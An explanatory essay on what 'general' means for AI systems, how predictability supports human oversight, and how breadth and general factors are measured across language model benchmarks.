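# What "general" means in artificial intelligence, and whether general systems are easier to predict

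## What do "general" and "predictable" mean when said of an AI system?

A general artificial intelligence (AI) system can do varied work rather than a single job. Researchers have pursued generality since the 1950s, and several companies now give "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as their goal. Predictability is how well someone can anticipate the results of using a system. People who give work to an AI system need some idea of where it will fail, and they have a lot to guess about when it accepts almost any request.

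A task is a kind of work, such as translating French or diagnosing an infection. An instance is a single case of a task, such as translating one sentence or diagnosing one patient. A benchmark is a fixed collection of instances with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A narrow system performs one task or a few closely related ones. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used symptoms and laboratory results to identify the bacterium making a patient ill. By contrast, a large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives, can draft a contract, correct a computer program and discuss an infection.

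### Three senses of generality

"General" most often refers to breadth, the range of tasks a system performs adequately. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), used this meaning when he argued that general AI has already arrived, because every earlier landmark system had one particular purpose while language models turned out to have a great many uses. Some formal attempts to score AGI also start from breadth. One, described in Fortune (2026), divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gives each AI model a percentage.

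People also use "general" to mean human-like flexibility, the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks with about as little experience as a person needs. This differs from breadth because it concerns what a system could soon learn to do rather than what it can do now. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same distinction between "potential" general intelligence, the capacity to acquire skills in many domains, and "actual" general intelligence, which shows in skills that an agent already has. The paper's experiments measured only actual performance.

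Intelligibility, a sense of "general" that writers spell out less often, is how far people can understand and anticipate a system with the concepts they use for one another. For example, someone who says a colleague will be late because she hates to leave work unfinished is predicting with everyday notions of wanting, believing and habit. Intelligibility can be counted as a kind of generality because our understanding of other people isn't tied to any one task, so a system that fits it would make sense to us across everything it does.

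A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. Suppose a company trains ten thousand separate programs, one for each office task, and puts them all behind a single text box. The result has breadth but no flexibility, because engineers must collect data and train another program before it can handle a new task. It is also not very intelligible, because watching it handle invoices teaches a user nothing about how it will handle receipts.

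A program might learn any new video game in the half hour a person would need, forget it when the next one begins, and win by moves that no player can make sense of. Such a program is flexible, but it has only one skill at any moment. A simple robot that carries parcels along a corridor will never do anything else, but onlookers can predict its next turn by saying that it wants to reach the far door and has not noticed the chair in its way.

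Adult humans have all three properties together, which is probably why one word came to serve for them.

### Capability and generalisation are different things

Capability is how difficult the tasks are that a system can solve, while generality is how many kinds of task it can solve. Discussions of "general intelligence" tend to conflate the two. A savant is brilliant at a small set of tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagined the reverse, an assistant that can do a wide range of things provided that all of them are simple. The assistant is more general, but the savant is more capable within its specialism. Proving a hard theorem shows that a program is capable, but doesn't show whether it could also book a train.

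The distinction matters because no agent has unlimited memory, energy or computing power, so none can solve every problem at every level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore proposed that an agent is fully general if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, even if that level is low, and built a metric on that idea. They gave an evolutionary example of how generality could be useful without great intelligence. If three situations are equally likely and equally rewarding, a species that copes with the two easier ones will tend to do better than a species that copes only with the hardest.

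Another related concept is generalisation, which in machine learning means that a system's performance on its training examples carries over to examples it has not seen, usually of the same kind. A spam filter that works well on tomorrow's email generalises well, but it is still a narrow system. A huge table of stored answers to questions in a thousand fields would have a sort of breadth without any generalisation. Generalisation is closer to generality when the new examples are of a new kind, because coping with those is part of what flexibility means.

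### From the General Problem Solver to AGI

The ambition to build a general system dates back at least to 1957, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw first proposed the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described it the following year. The program treated a problem as two expressions, the one you have and the one you want, with a set of rules for transforming the first into the second. Each new subject would need only its own expressions and rules, while the method for handling goals and subgoals stayed the same. Newell already linked generality with human-likeness in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, which said the program was meant to explore both the general mechanisms of problem-solving and how humans solve problems.

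John McCarthy, a founder of the field, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality. In his draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), he observed that much research had gone into programs for single activities such as chess, and asked for an AI that could "tackle any problem doable by a human". He never published the lecture. McCarthy (1986) returned to the subject in a paper also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1987, and found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever".

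McCarthy criticized GPS because problems do not in general take the form of one expression to transform into another, and most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not fit into rules for such transformations. He thought the deeper problem was common sense. No one knew how to write down what everybody knows about moving objects, families or buying and selling in a form that any program could use. Each attempt ran into exceptions. For example, an axiom that birds can fly must exclude penguins, then dead birds, then birds with their feet in concrete, and a critic can always think of another exception.

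One of his examples was MYCIN, which had many rules that led from symptoms to bacteria but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. This gap matters for intelligibility as well as breadth, because a doctor who read the rules one by one might find each of them sensible and wrongly assume that the program understood infection.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the military consequences of new technology. The phrase seems to have spread independently of his paper. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he was editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought the title too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".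 The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learnt of Gubrud's earlier use only some years after adopting the phrase.

Language models have since avoided McCarthy's obstacle by learning common-sense facts from text, so nobody has to write the axioms. However, an engineer could look up whether a fact was in a hand-written database, and there is no such simple check for a language model, so its users have to predict what it will get right.

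### What predictability is, and for whom

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate an AI system's "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as correctness or safety. Its main example is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, which all have an overall success rate of 62.5% but differ in which journeys they fail on. Car A's success depends only on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map has a good idea of what to expect. Car B's depends only on how thick the fog is. Predicting the success of C or D requires knowing both conditions. The failures of E and F are scattered, and no simple combination of the two conditions predicts them.

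Most people would rather own A than F, even though their average scores are equal. With A, the owner can let the car drive on the roads it handles and take the wheel on the others.

The paper turns this into a formula. In its simplest version, the unpredictability of a system is

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \,\right]$$

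Here *i* is the instance, *s* the system and *u* the user. The forecast p̂ gives a probability to each possible outcome *V*, and *v* is the outcome that actually occurs. *S* is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. F is the family of forecasters we consider, and *b* is a budget that limits them, for example in data, computing power or the number of facts they may use. The formula gives the average penalty of the best forecaster in the family, which is zero if its forecasts are perfect.

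A common choice for the penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If each journey either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only the 62.5% average and always forecasts it will have a Brier score of about 0.234 for each of the six cars. A forecaster who also knows how winding the road is can do far better for car A, but hardly any better for car F.

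Some uncertainty remains however good the forecaster is. For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even the best possible forecast, 0.7, has a Brier score of 0.21. A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, as does one that always succeeds. Predictability alone is therefore of little use, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends weighing it against the success rate. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents look for rewards in a virtual arena, an entrant named Sparklemotion was more accurate than another named Juohmaru but much less predictable, so a buyer might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

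It follows that a claim that some system is predictable is incomplete until it names an outcome, a predictor and a time.

Predicting an AI system can mean predicting whether it will succeed on a given instance, which specific action it will take, or what average score it will get on a benchmark. A system can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another. A program that labels every email "not spam" always takes the same action, so its actions are perfectly predictable. But predicting which emails it will get wrong requires knowing which ones are spam, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve. A customer who requests a marketing speech, by contrast, hopes for wording that nobody could have predicted, and wants assurance only that the speech will follow the outline, offend no one and sell the product.

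Developers have had considerable success in forecasting a language model's average error from its computing power, data and parameters (adjustable internal numbers), using regularities known as scaling laws. But a user can't judge from an average whether to trust the next answer. In the Animal-AI data, a forecaster that used each agent's own average had a Brier score of 0.176. When it was also given the size, distance and position of the reward in each instance, the score fell to 0.154, a real but modest improvement. Much of the forecaster's success came from the identity of the agent.

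Predictability depends just as much on who or what makes the prediction. Any fully deterministic system is perfectly predictable given unlimited computing power, but that doesn't help a user in practice. The forecaster may be a user, a developer, the system itself estimating its own confidence, or an assessor, which is a separate statistical model trained on records of past successes and failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment that compared an assessor with self-estimates for four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on the task of putting messy data into a standard format. The self-estimates were slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.096 for the largest version, against 0.125 for the assessor. But the assessor made its forecasts without running the model, which self-estimates require. Rejecting every request to which the assessor gave less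 than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

Human forecasters, by contrast, have useful information about which questions are hard but often fail to apply it, as later studies of users' predictions show.

A forecast can be made years before a system exists, just before it runs, or after it has produced an output but before anyone uses it. A filter can judge a chatbot's answer more easily by reading it before the user sees it than by reading only the question. Forecasts for systems that do not exist yet usually concern averages and trends, and give little information about particular answers.

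### Prediction, explanation and oversight

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anybody could have anticipated the failure, rather than why it happened. An explanation after the event helps to assign blame and perhaps to repair the robot, but it does not get the parcel delivered, and it may not help with the next failure if that one has another cause. Explanations from language models carry a further risk, because a model can produce a plausible, human-sounding account of its answer that has little to do with how it reached the answer. A forecast is easier to check, since one can wait and see whether it comes true.

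A good explanation of one failure often lets people predict others, but neither explanation nor prediction guarantees the other. Weather forecasters using purely statistical methods can be right about tomorrow without any account of the physics, and historians can explain wars that nobody predicted.

Oversight is people's ability to check what a system does and to reject, correct or stop it. It depends on prediction because people rarely have time to check everything. A supervisor who has ten thousand outputs and time to read two hundred may catch most of the errors if they cluster in places the supervisor can foresee. If the errors could be anywhere, choosing which outputs to read is little better than picking at random. Prediction also lets people define what the paper calls a validity envelope, the conditions under which success is likely enough and the forecast of success is reliable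 enough. The system can work with light supervision under those conditions, and people decline to use it outside them. Putting a person "in the loop" without this knowledge can create a false sense of security.

An overseer can largely do without forecasts and inspect each output as it arrives when checking is easy and mistakes are reversible. A programmer who runs the test suite after every change, for example, has little need to guess which changes will fail. Oversight depends more on prediction when outputs are harder to check, as with a long report whose errors only an expert could find, or when mistakes can do more harm before the check, as with a car on a mountain road.

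### Feeling able to predict

Users also have an impression of how predictable a system is, and they act on it whether or not it is sound. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire to measure this impression, which they divide into three facets. The epistemic facet is whether users think they have seen enough of the system's behaviour to know what it does. The aleatory facet is whether the system seems to follow a steady pattern rather than act partly at random. The effective facet is users' overall sense of being able to tell how the system will respond. Schuff, Adel and Vu believe this facet includes more than the other two combined.

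They began with sixty candidate statements. Six experts and then twenty-five members of the public helped to trim and reword them. After a first study with 200 participants, they kept six statements, two for each facet. One of them is "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is the score.

In that first study, participants saw an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and in how consistent the program was. If the questionnaire works, scores should differ between versions, and they did. The version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and the scores distinguished six of the ten pairs of versions. Answers to the six statements were also very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha,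 a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.96). The evidence for three separate facets is weaker, because scores on them correlated at around 0.9. In these data, a single overall feeling describes the answers about as well as three facets do.

A second study, with another 200 people, compared this feeling with how well participants could actually predict a system. The system was a simple program that added up positive and negative values for the words in a restaurant review and classified its mood as positive or negative. Participants studied twenty of its decisions, half of them wrong, and then guessed what it would decide about new sentences. For some participants, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word values to make the program harder to predict. Others saw a heatmap or bar chart with each decision, showing how important each word was.

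Noise made people's guesses significantly worse but did not change their ratings of predictability. Heatmaps produced higher ratings than bar charts showing the same information, but did not make guesses more accurate. Across all participants, the simple correlation between feeling able to predict the system and predicting it correctly was negligible, at 0.05. However, Schuff and colleagues found that higher ratings went with somewhat better guesses in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors, so the feeling may be slightly informative. In the same model, people who trusted the system more predicted it less accurately.

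People noticed inconsistency in the shape-sorting program but missed it in the review-reading one. The suggested explanation is that everybody has an opinion about whether "Average food at best" is a compliment. Participants may have mistaken their own judgement of the sentence for knowledge of the program, whereas they had no such judgement to rely on with coloured shapes. The experiment did not test this hypothesis directly, and each noisy version had only twenty-five participants. If the hypothesis is right, systems that deal with familiar material will tend to feel more predictable than they are. Language models would be an obvious place to look for the effect, but the program in this study was a transparent word-counter, chosen so that its explanations would be accurate, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a system whose workings nobody can read.

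## How is breadth of task coverage measured?

To measure breadth, someone has to choose a set of tasks, decide how much each one counts, and set a standard for adequate performance. A program that translates between any two of forty languages performs 1,560 tasks if each direction counts separately, but only one if all translation counts as a single task. Nobody has found a neutral way to count, and the main measures differ mostly in how they choose and weight their tasks.

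### Universal intelligence

One option is to include every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this phrase into a formula.

An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to those actions, and its response includes a reward, a number measuring how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Chess, a maze or a day's office work can be described in the same way.

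The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score Υ (upsilon) is a weighted sum of *V* over every environment in *E*, where the weight halves with each extra bit of complexity.

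The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and they can't all have an equal share of a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. These weights reward agents that expect simple patterns. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong.

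The weights depend on how complex an environment is to describe, not on how difficult it is. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low score because it plays only chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher, since it can learn simple patterns in a great many environments. Agents have to learn each environment from its rewards, so a high score requires some flexibility as well as breadth, and the formula doesn't separate the two. It also ignores the computing resources an agent uses, so a system that looked up its actions in an impossibly large table would score as well as one that worked them out.

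Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Finding that program requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a sample of simulated environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

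### The weights decide the result

The weights fall so quickly that an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe counts for about 10³⁰ times less. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet the score depends almost completely on those at or below it. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. A program that sets the task of translating French would have to contain a good deal of French, so the work people want general systems to do barely affects the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore welcomes the verbal definition but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the mathematical one.

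The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which the theory calls the reference machine. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter accepted that this could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

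Without such a restriction, the effect can be arbitrarily large. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this using AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by construction. The proof uses an environment in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the weights give nearly all of the total to this environment and a positive share to every other, AIXI's score falls almost to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. The paper also shows that every policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some choice of weights.

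These weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agreed that reference machines like the ones in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They considered requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Universal intelligence remains useful as a precise statement of an idea, but as a measurement of breadth it depends on the choice of reference machine, which the theory doesn't determine.

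### Can anything be general over all tasks?

Weighting all possible problems equally leads to a well-known objection to the idea of general intelligence, even though it might look fairer. According to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, no method then does better on average than any other.

For example, suppose a system has a thousand days of weather records and must predict whether it will rain tomorrow. For every possible world with that history in which it rains, there is another with the same history in which it stays dry. If all these worlds count equally, any forecast is right in half of them, whatever method produced it. Some critics have concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all worlds equally.

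Anyone who calls an AI system general can give a similar reply. Most of the worlds in the equal-weight average have no pattern that connects the past with the future. The tasks people want done come from a world where words keep their meanings from one day to the next and dropped cups fall, so a system loses nothing of practical value by failing in other worlds.

This seems to me a good reply in the abstract, but it has a price.

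Whether a system is "general" depends on both the system and the collection of tasks considered. Anyone who calls a system general therefore has to say which tasks they mean, and the answer can go out of date as the work people want done changes.

### Human abilities as the list of tasks

Human beings are the usual example of general intelligence, so another approach is to base the list of tasks on what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is breadth, and proficiency is close to capability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that an earlier framework, *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), also distinguished the two, calling them breadth and depth.

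Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They chose ten broad domains, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided most of them into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. A total of 100% signifies AGI. They reported scores for two of OpenAI's language models, with each domain marked out of 10:

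| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts familiar to most educated people | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0 | 0 |
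| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed scores for only these two models, so the figures date from 2025 and are not a guide to current systems.

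The list excludes physical skills, such as movement and touch, and specialised professional know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't directly predict how much work a system could automate. They specify the abilities and give examples, but leave testers to use the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but two careful testers could arrive at different scores.

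*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, rates this definition highly for its long-tested methods and its precise standard of comparison, the well-educated adult. But it identifies the lack of a rule on whether success in response to a prompt is enough as a gap. A system might solve a problem whenever someone states it clearly, yet fail to identify the same problem during a longer task.

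A more basic worry is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Legg and Hutter raised it in 2007 about an earlier proposal to give AI systems human intelligence tests. Such tests are designed on the assumption that the person taking them is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions. That is safe to assume about people, but a machine could be such a bundle and get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for strength in one to hide weakness in another. But inferring from a few test items that a machine can do everything else a person with the same score could do still relies on evidence about people.

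Weighting the ten domains equally is also a choice. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which are all school subjects. If those three formed a single domain, leaving eight in the average, its score would fall from 57% to about 47%. Equal weighting also makes speed count for as much as reasoning, though a buyer who needs a system for legal research may reasonably not care how quickly it can point with a mouse.

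An ordinary average also lets strengths cancel out weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining a range of averages, some of which penalise imbalance much more heavily. On that measure GPT-5 scores about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together before taking a root, would give both models zero because neither could store new long-term memories. The right average depends on the use. Poor hearing hardly matters in a system that only edits text, but skill at calculus can't make up for a lack of memory in an assistant that has to learn a household's habits over months.

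### The case for measuring breadth alone

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure breadth directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. Intelligence tests for AI, they say, assume that a system should do well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent everything worth testing (stability), and that a real underlying capacity, intelligence, explains the scores (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only the generality assumption.

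Part of their evidence is that scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles often used as an intelligence test, did not reliably match rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. High scores also did not reliably carry over to practical work such as extracting names from documents. They also appeal to Occam's razor. If several tasks make overlapping demands, a system that is good at one will tend to be good at the others, so a hidden trait may not be needed to explain the pattern.

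Their first definition of generality is an average:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\big[f_M(t)\big]$$

*M* is the model, *t* is a task, and *f* is the model's performance on that task, from 0 to 1. *Q* is a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up.

The definition is clear and makes no claims about the mind, which is an advantage over arguing about what intelligence is. However, it doesn't specify *Q*, which plays the same role as the weights in universal intelligence. Dhar and colleagues say evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample can be representative only of a particular population of tasks. Two laboratories with different customers could each measure breadth honestly and disagree about which model is broader. They could resolve this by agreeing on a population of tasks, but that would bring back much of the stability assumption.

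Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in generality optimises for all three sports. The one who believes in stability prepares for only two and fails at polo. The one who believes in realism looks for a common "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that one can aim for breadth without assuming stability or realism. It is a much weaker argument against those assumptions, because the second engineer is given only two sports to prepare for, and the third is looking for a common ability that, by stipulation, can't exist. Whether performance on different tasks has a common source is an empirical question, which researchers try to answer by computing statistical capability indices from actual scores.

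Dhar and colleagues also give two mathematical definitions of generality that can conflict. They first define it as an average, then argue that averages mislead and redefine it as the inverse of spread, where spread measures how widely a system's successes scatter along a scale of difficulty. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and a second solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder. The second can never have the lower average, because it solves everything the first does and much more. But under the paper's formula, the first is about 32 times as general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whose work Dhar and colleagues cite for the inverse-spread definition, would count both systems as fully general.

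Dhar and colleagues also state a theorem that, with *n* tasks and *m* questions on each, the uncertainty about a model's average performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). Their derivation gives a less favourable result, the sum of one term that shrinks with 1/√*m* and another that shrinks with 1/√*n*. With 100 tasks and 10,000 questions on each, and leaving constants aside, the stated result gives 0.001 and the derivation gives 0.11. More questions on the same hundred tasks would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about untested tasks.

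The corrected result still supports their practical advice, perhaps more strongly than the original did. To measure breadth on a fixed budget, an evaluator should usually add new tasks rather than more questions on old ones. But the result assumes that evaluators draw tasks at random from *Q*. In practice they tend to choose tasks that are easy to score, and adding more of these won't show how a system does on work that is hard to score.

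Dhar and colleagues support their objection to single intelligence tests better than they support their alternative. A mismatch between ARC and LMArena is a good reason not to choose a model by its ARC score alone, but they don't show that a broad average would have predicted users' preferences any better.

### What an average cannot show

Dhar and colleagues identify the main weakness of any average. Two systems can have the same mean score although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A user could plan around the second system quite easily by leaving the hardest tasks to people, but would probably find the first baffling.

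A profile such as the ten-domain table is more informative than its total. A user who sees GPT-5's zero for memory storage knows not to rely on it to remember last week's instructions, but couldn't learn that from the total of 57%. Domain scores also leave out detail, so a user can't tell from a score of 4 out of 10 for working memory whether the model will lose track of a particular list.

Like the success rate shared by the six self-driving cars, breadth scores therefore don't show where a system makes its errors. Two clinic assistants could have identical scores even if one makes errors only on children's doses, where a pharmacist can check for them, and the other makes them anywhere.

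## Does strength on one task predict strength on another?

A breadth score helps predict performance on untested tasks only if systems that do well on the tested tasks also tend to do well on others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904, and psychologists, who call it the positive manifold, have since found it in many populations. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

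### How a general factor comes out of test scores

Spearman proposed that one hidden quantity, *g* for general intelligence, lay behind the correlations, and he invented an early form of factor analysis to estimate it. The analyst first standardises each test, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation so that all tests are on the same scale. In the simplest version, each standardised score is then split into two parts:

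$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *z* is person *i*'s score on test *j*, and *g* is that person's level on the general factor. The loading λ (lambda) is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *e* is the part of the score specific to that person on that test. If the *e* terms are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. The analyst estimates the loadings by finding the ones that best fit the observed correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, and averaging the squares over all the tests gives the share for the whole set. In human samples this share is typically 40 to 50%.

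Many studies of AI use a close relative of this method, principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of standardised scores that captures the most variance. If every pair among *K* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 63% of the variance across four tests but only 51% across thirty-nine. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore only roughly comparable, and a high figure from four or five tests is less impressive than it looks.

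The general factor comes from differences between the members of a group, so a single system has no general factor, and neither does a group of identical systems. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, stresses that the positive manifold depends on both the tests and the population, so the same tests can produce a different factor in a different population. An individual can have a score on the factor, much as a person can have an IQ, but this score is a position relative to the rest of the group. Standardising the scores removes each test's average, so the factor contains no information about which tests are hard for everybody.

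Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern of correlations rather than for human-level performance. By that definition, a population of weak chatbots could have general intelligence if the stronger ones were better at every task. General intelligence in this sense is different from breadth, flexibility or intelligibility.

A factor such as *g* may also be only a summary of correlations that have some other cause, rather than a single capacity in the mind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites one such explanation, Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, which anticipates Dhar and colleagues' point about tasks with overlapping demands. If the mind contains a thousand unrelated small skills and each test draws on several hundred of them, scores will correlate even though none of the skills is general.

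### Factor studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but a method that weighs fit against simplicity favoured three factors over one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling, which is the skill of predicting the next piece of text. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting raw text, so a change that improves one ability may damage another. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, though a second method less sensitive to small samples also produced three factors.

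Ilić and Gignac studied many more models, 591 in all, after removing near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public repository. Each model had scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, much higher than the figure for humans. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had predicted four separate abilities beneath the general one, but that structure did not fit, so they settled on a general factor plus a weaker one for reading and specialist knowledge.

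Part of the gap between models and people probably comes from the length of the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and longer tests have less of the random error that weakens correlations. Even among the six shortest tests, however, the average correlation was 0.63.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covered 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is usually one design built in several sizes. The first principal component of the models' benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the other two reflected mathematics and programming.

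Studies from 2026 also found that a single factor accounts for most of the variance in models' benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on that factor. According to the paper, this is partly a defect of the benchmarks, because ten tests that measure the same thing provide little more information than one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the highest figure, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics.

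### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on these correlations to put models from different years on one scale. No single benchmark can do this for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that resembles the way exam boards place candidates and questions on a common scale. In essence it assumes that

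$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the available scores, so two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

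Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among about fifteen benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small drop. If scores followed a bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that when one of two randomly chosen models did better on one benchmark, it also did better on another about 77% of the time. That is useful for drawing up a shortlist, even though the second benchmark would reverse the order nearly one time in four.

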